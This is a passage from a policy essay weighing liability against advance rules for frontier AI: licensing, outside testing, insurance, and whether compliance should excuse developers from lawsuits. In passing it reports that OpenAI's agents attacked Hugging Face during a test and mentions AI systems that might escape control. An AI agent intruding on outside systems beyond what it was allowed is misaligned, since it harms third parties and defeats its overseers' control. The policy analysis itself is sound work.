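According to Pringle, Amodei's essay suggested that US government support would be needed to coordinate safety standards worldwide and make them legally binding. Altman told Fortune that governments should "put guardrails around this technology". Neither measure would protect a developer from lawsuits unless the law also made compliance a defence. OpenAI had supported that kind of protection earlier in the year, when it backed the Illinois bill on critical harm, and Anthropic had opposed it. Bessent's accusation therefore fits OpenAI's record better than Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's later draft of a federal bill would have overridden some state laws, and since accident law is mostly state law, a loosely worded override could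 also protect developers from lawsuits.

Sacks's confidence in liability is reasonable if he is right that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", as he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). If the worst plausible accident would cost $50 billion, Anthropic or Alphabet could pay for it, and strict liability would give them a strong reason to prevent it. But Bessent was discussing a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter a company from taking that risk.

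Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wants developers to pay for the damage they cause but doesn't think this is a reason to oppose regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, points to commercial aviation, which has both liability and regulation. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who gives cars, drugs and financial services as further examples. In those industries, she writes, the government sets standards, checks that companies meet them and investigates incidents, and companies are also liable for violations and harm.

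Aviation also shows how regulation and liability can make up for each other's failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved Boeing's 737 MAX after letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people. The approval did not stop their families from suing, and the agency grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which a damages award could not have done. The example is a weaker argument for licensing AI, because engineers know much more about how to test a wing than how to test an AI system. Boeing could also pay for a crash, so the example doesn't show how well rules work when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes.

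President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But a developer deciding on precautions has to guess how the president will use that power.

### The case against advance rules

Weil argues that a safety rule requires agreement beforehand on how large the risk is and how much to spend on reducing it. Experts disagree so much about AI that legislators may pass a rule that is too lax to help or stricter than necessary. A company also has little reason to do more than a rule requires, and once its product is approved, it has less reason to keep making the product safer.

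The developer knows more than the regulator, which is a strong argument for relying on liability when the developer can pay for the harm. When an accident is larger than the developer can pay for, it bears only part of the cost of being wrong. A regulator can also use the developer's knowledge by requiring it to propose its own precautions and show that they work.

Rules also go out of date, and political institutions are slow to act, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A number written into a statute is especially likely to become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses the most serious kind of risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but better training methods could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer. A legislature can deal with this by setting the goal itself and letting an agency revise the details every year.

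Lawsuits are also slow. Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more. Fishermen harmed by the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989 waited until 2008 for the Supreme Court to decide how much Exxon owed in punitive damages. Senator Josh Hawley replied to Marcus that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. The threat does deter companies before a verdict, but less so if the verdict is years away. A company that could earn 10 per cent a year on its money would treat a $100 billion payment due in ten years as equivalent to about $39 billion today, unless it expected the court to add interest.

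At the same hearing, Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they supervise. He gave no evidence, but the certification of the 737 MAX is a fair example. Requiring approval can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a review cost $50 million, a developer with $200 billion would spend 0.025 per cent of its assets on it, while one with $200 million would spend a quarter. Exempting small developers would help competition, but it would also exempt those with dangerous systems, whom liability deters least.

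Public funding for reviews would reduce the burden on small firms. Publishing the results would make favouritism easier to spot, and keeping the right to sue would let victims seek compensation if an agency came to favour developers. Hawley now supports both regulation and liability, according to Marcus.

Requiring a licence before release can delay AI systems that save lives. Suppose a medical AI system would save 10,000 people a year. During a three-month review, 2,500 people would die whom the system would have saved. If the review halved a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, it would save 4,000 lives on average, given a population of 8 billion, so it would be worth the delay. If the chance were one in 10 million, or if the review reduced the one-in-a-million chance by only a tenth, more people would die because of the delay than the review would save on average. Nobody can yet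 measure such small risks well enough to tell these cases apart.

Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but seldom notices when a good one arrives late. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration became famous for refusing to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. A deadline for decisions would limit the delay, but an overworked agency might then let something dangerous through. Licensing only the few most capable AI systems would keep the agency's workload down.

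A national licensing requirement cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing an equally dangerous system. If a foreign developer released one three months after a licensing review held back a domestic system, the review would have delayed the danger by only three months. National liability law has much the same weakness when the foreign developer keeps its assets abroad.

### How much does the authority have to know?

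A reporting duty requires the least knowledge from the authority, which has to define the incidents to be reported and be able to catch companies that hide them. In January 2026 Amodei called transparency legislation "the right place to start", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Reports help officials learn enough to use stricter tools, though they do not stop a careless company by themselves.

To set a safety standard, a regulator must know which precautions work and whether they are worth their cost. It probably knows enough to require companies to isolate the computers on which they test hacking agents, but it could not prescribe a training method that reliably makes a system honest, because nobody has one.

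If the authority requires outside testing, it can let the developer choose its own precautions, but it must know which dangers to test for and which testers to trust. Constantin reports that Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Licensing requires the most from the authority, which must decide how much risk is acceptable and whether a particular system is below that level. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs would take about 3 million test runs without a failure.

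When it is unclear whether an AI system is safe, the burden of proof determines whether it can be released. The system stays off the market if the law requires the developer to prove that it is safe, but can go ahead if the government has to prove that it is dangerous. There is a good case for putting the burden on the developer when damages for the potential harm could not be collected, because officials can later approve a safe system that they wrongly refused, but they may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

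### Matching the tool to the harm

The best combination depends on who could pay if something went wrong:

| Harm | Example | What liability can do | What advance rules should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the firm's assets | A developer with $200 billion causes a $5 billion accident | Strict liability does most of the work | A duty to report incidents |
| Above its assets but within its insurance | A start-up with $2 million and $100 million of cover causes a $50 million accident | Works through the insurer, if premiums depend on care | Compulsory insurance and a basic safety standard |
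| Beyond insurance but payable by the state | An attack on the power grid costs $1 trillion | Encourages mainly cheap precautions | Outside testing, standards for limiting damage and a fee based on risk |
| Uncollectable, even with the state's help | A disaster ends the courts or kills everyone | Works only indirectly, through smaller harms and near misses | A licence |

Nobody knows beforehand how large an accident will be, so the rules for a company have to depend on the worst harm its systems could plausibly cause. A frontier developer might face every requirement in the table, while the start-up would need only insurance, a basic standard and a duty to report.

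A licence also has to apply early enough to prevent the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a licence that covered only release would not have prevented the intrusion. For systems that might escape control, the authority would also have to approve the conditions for training and internal testing. That would give officials much more to judge and developers more reason to complain of delay.

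### Should obeying the rules excuse a developer from liability?

Developers might accept strict rules more readily if compliance protected them from lawsuits. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball (2025) considers two such bargains. In the first, developers could submit to a central regulator in return for complete protection or a firm limit on damages. In the second, the industry or a standards body could write best practices, and developers that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance. Ball worries that politics would distort a central regulator's decisions and that legal protection based on best practices would weaken over time. He also thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme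 costs.

In American law, whether federal approval protects a manufacturer from liability depends partly on the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient's claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld a $6.7 million award to a musician who had lost part of her arm, in a case over a drug warning label that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. In an ordinary negligence case, obeying a safety rule helps the defendant but does not usually rule out liability.

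*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) gives the best argument for treating regulatory compliance as a defence to liability. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful firm may fear lawsuits and abandon an activity that would benefit society. Regulators can reduce that fear by examining the firm beforehand and setting standards for it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that compliance should sometimes end liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. A full defence makes most sense for a useful product whose risks the regulator understands well, and regulators do not yet understand the risks of frontier AI that well.

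A full defence would also undo the benefit of combining rules with liability. If passing the basic test excused all ten developers in the earlier example from liability, the two with dangerous systems would stop running the further test, and the regulator would again have to require it of everyone.

Reducing damages to reward compliance may achieve nothing when a firm is judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $100 billion of harm, and the law halves the damages because the developer obeyed the rules. The developer still owes $50 billion and loses everything, so the discount gives it no reason to comply. A discount that brought the damages below $20 billion would reward compliance, but victims would then receive even less than the fifth of their losses they could otherwise recover.

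A compliance defence that covered smaller accidents and near misses would remove lawsuits that might give early warning of a disaster whose damages could not be collected. It would be safer to let courts treat compliance as evidence of care, and to give it more weight when independent testers have examined the system. A developer that misled the testers should lose this benefit. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes.
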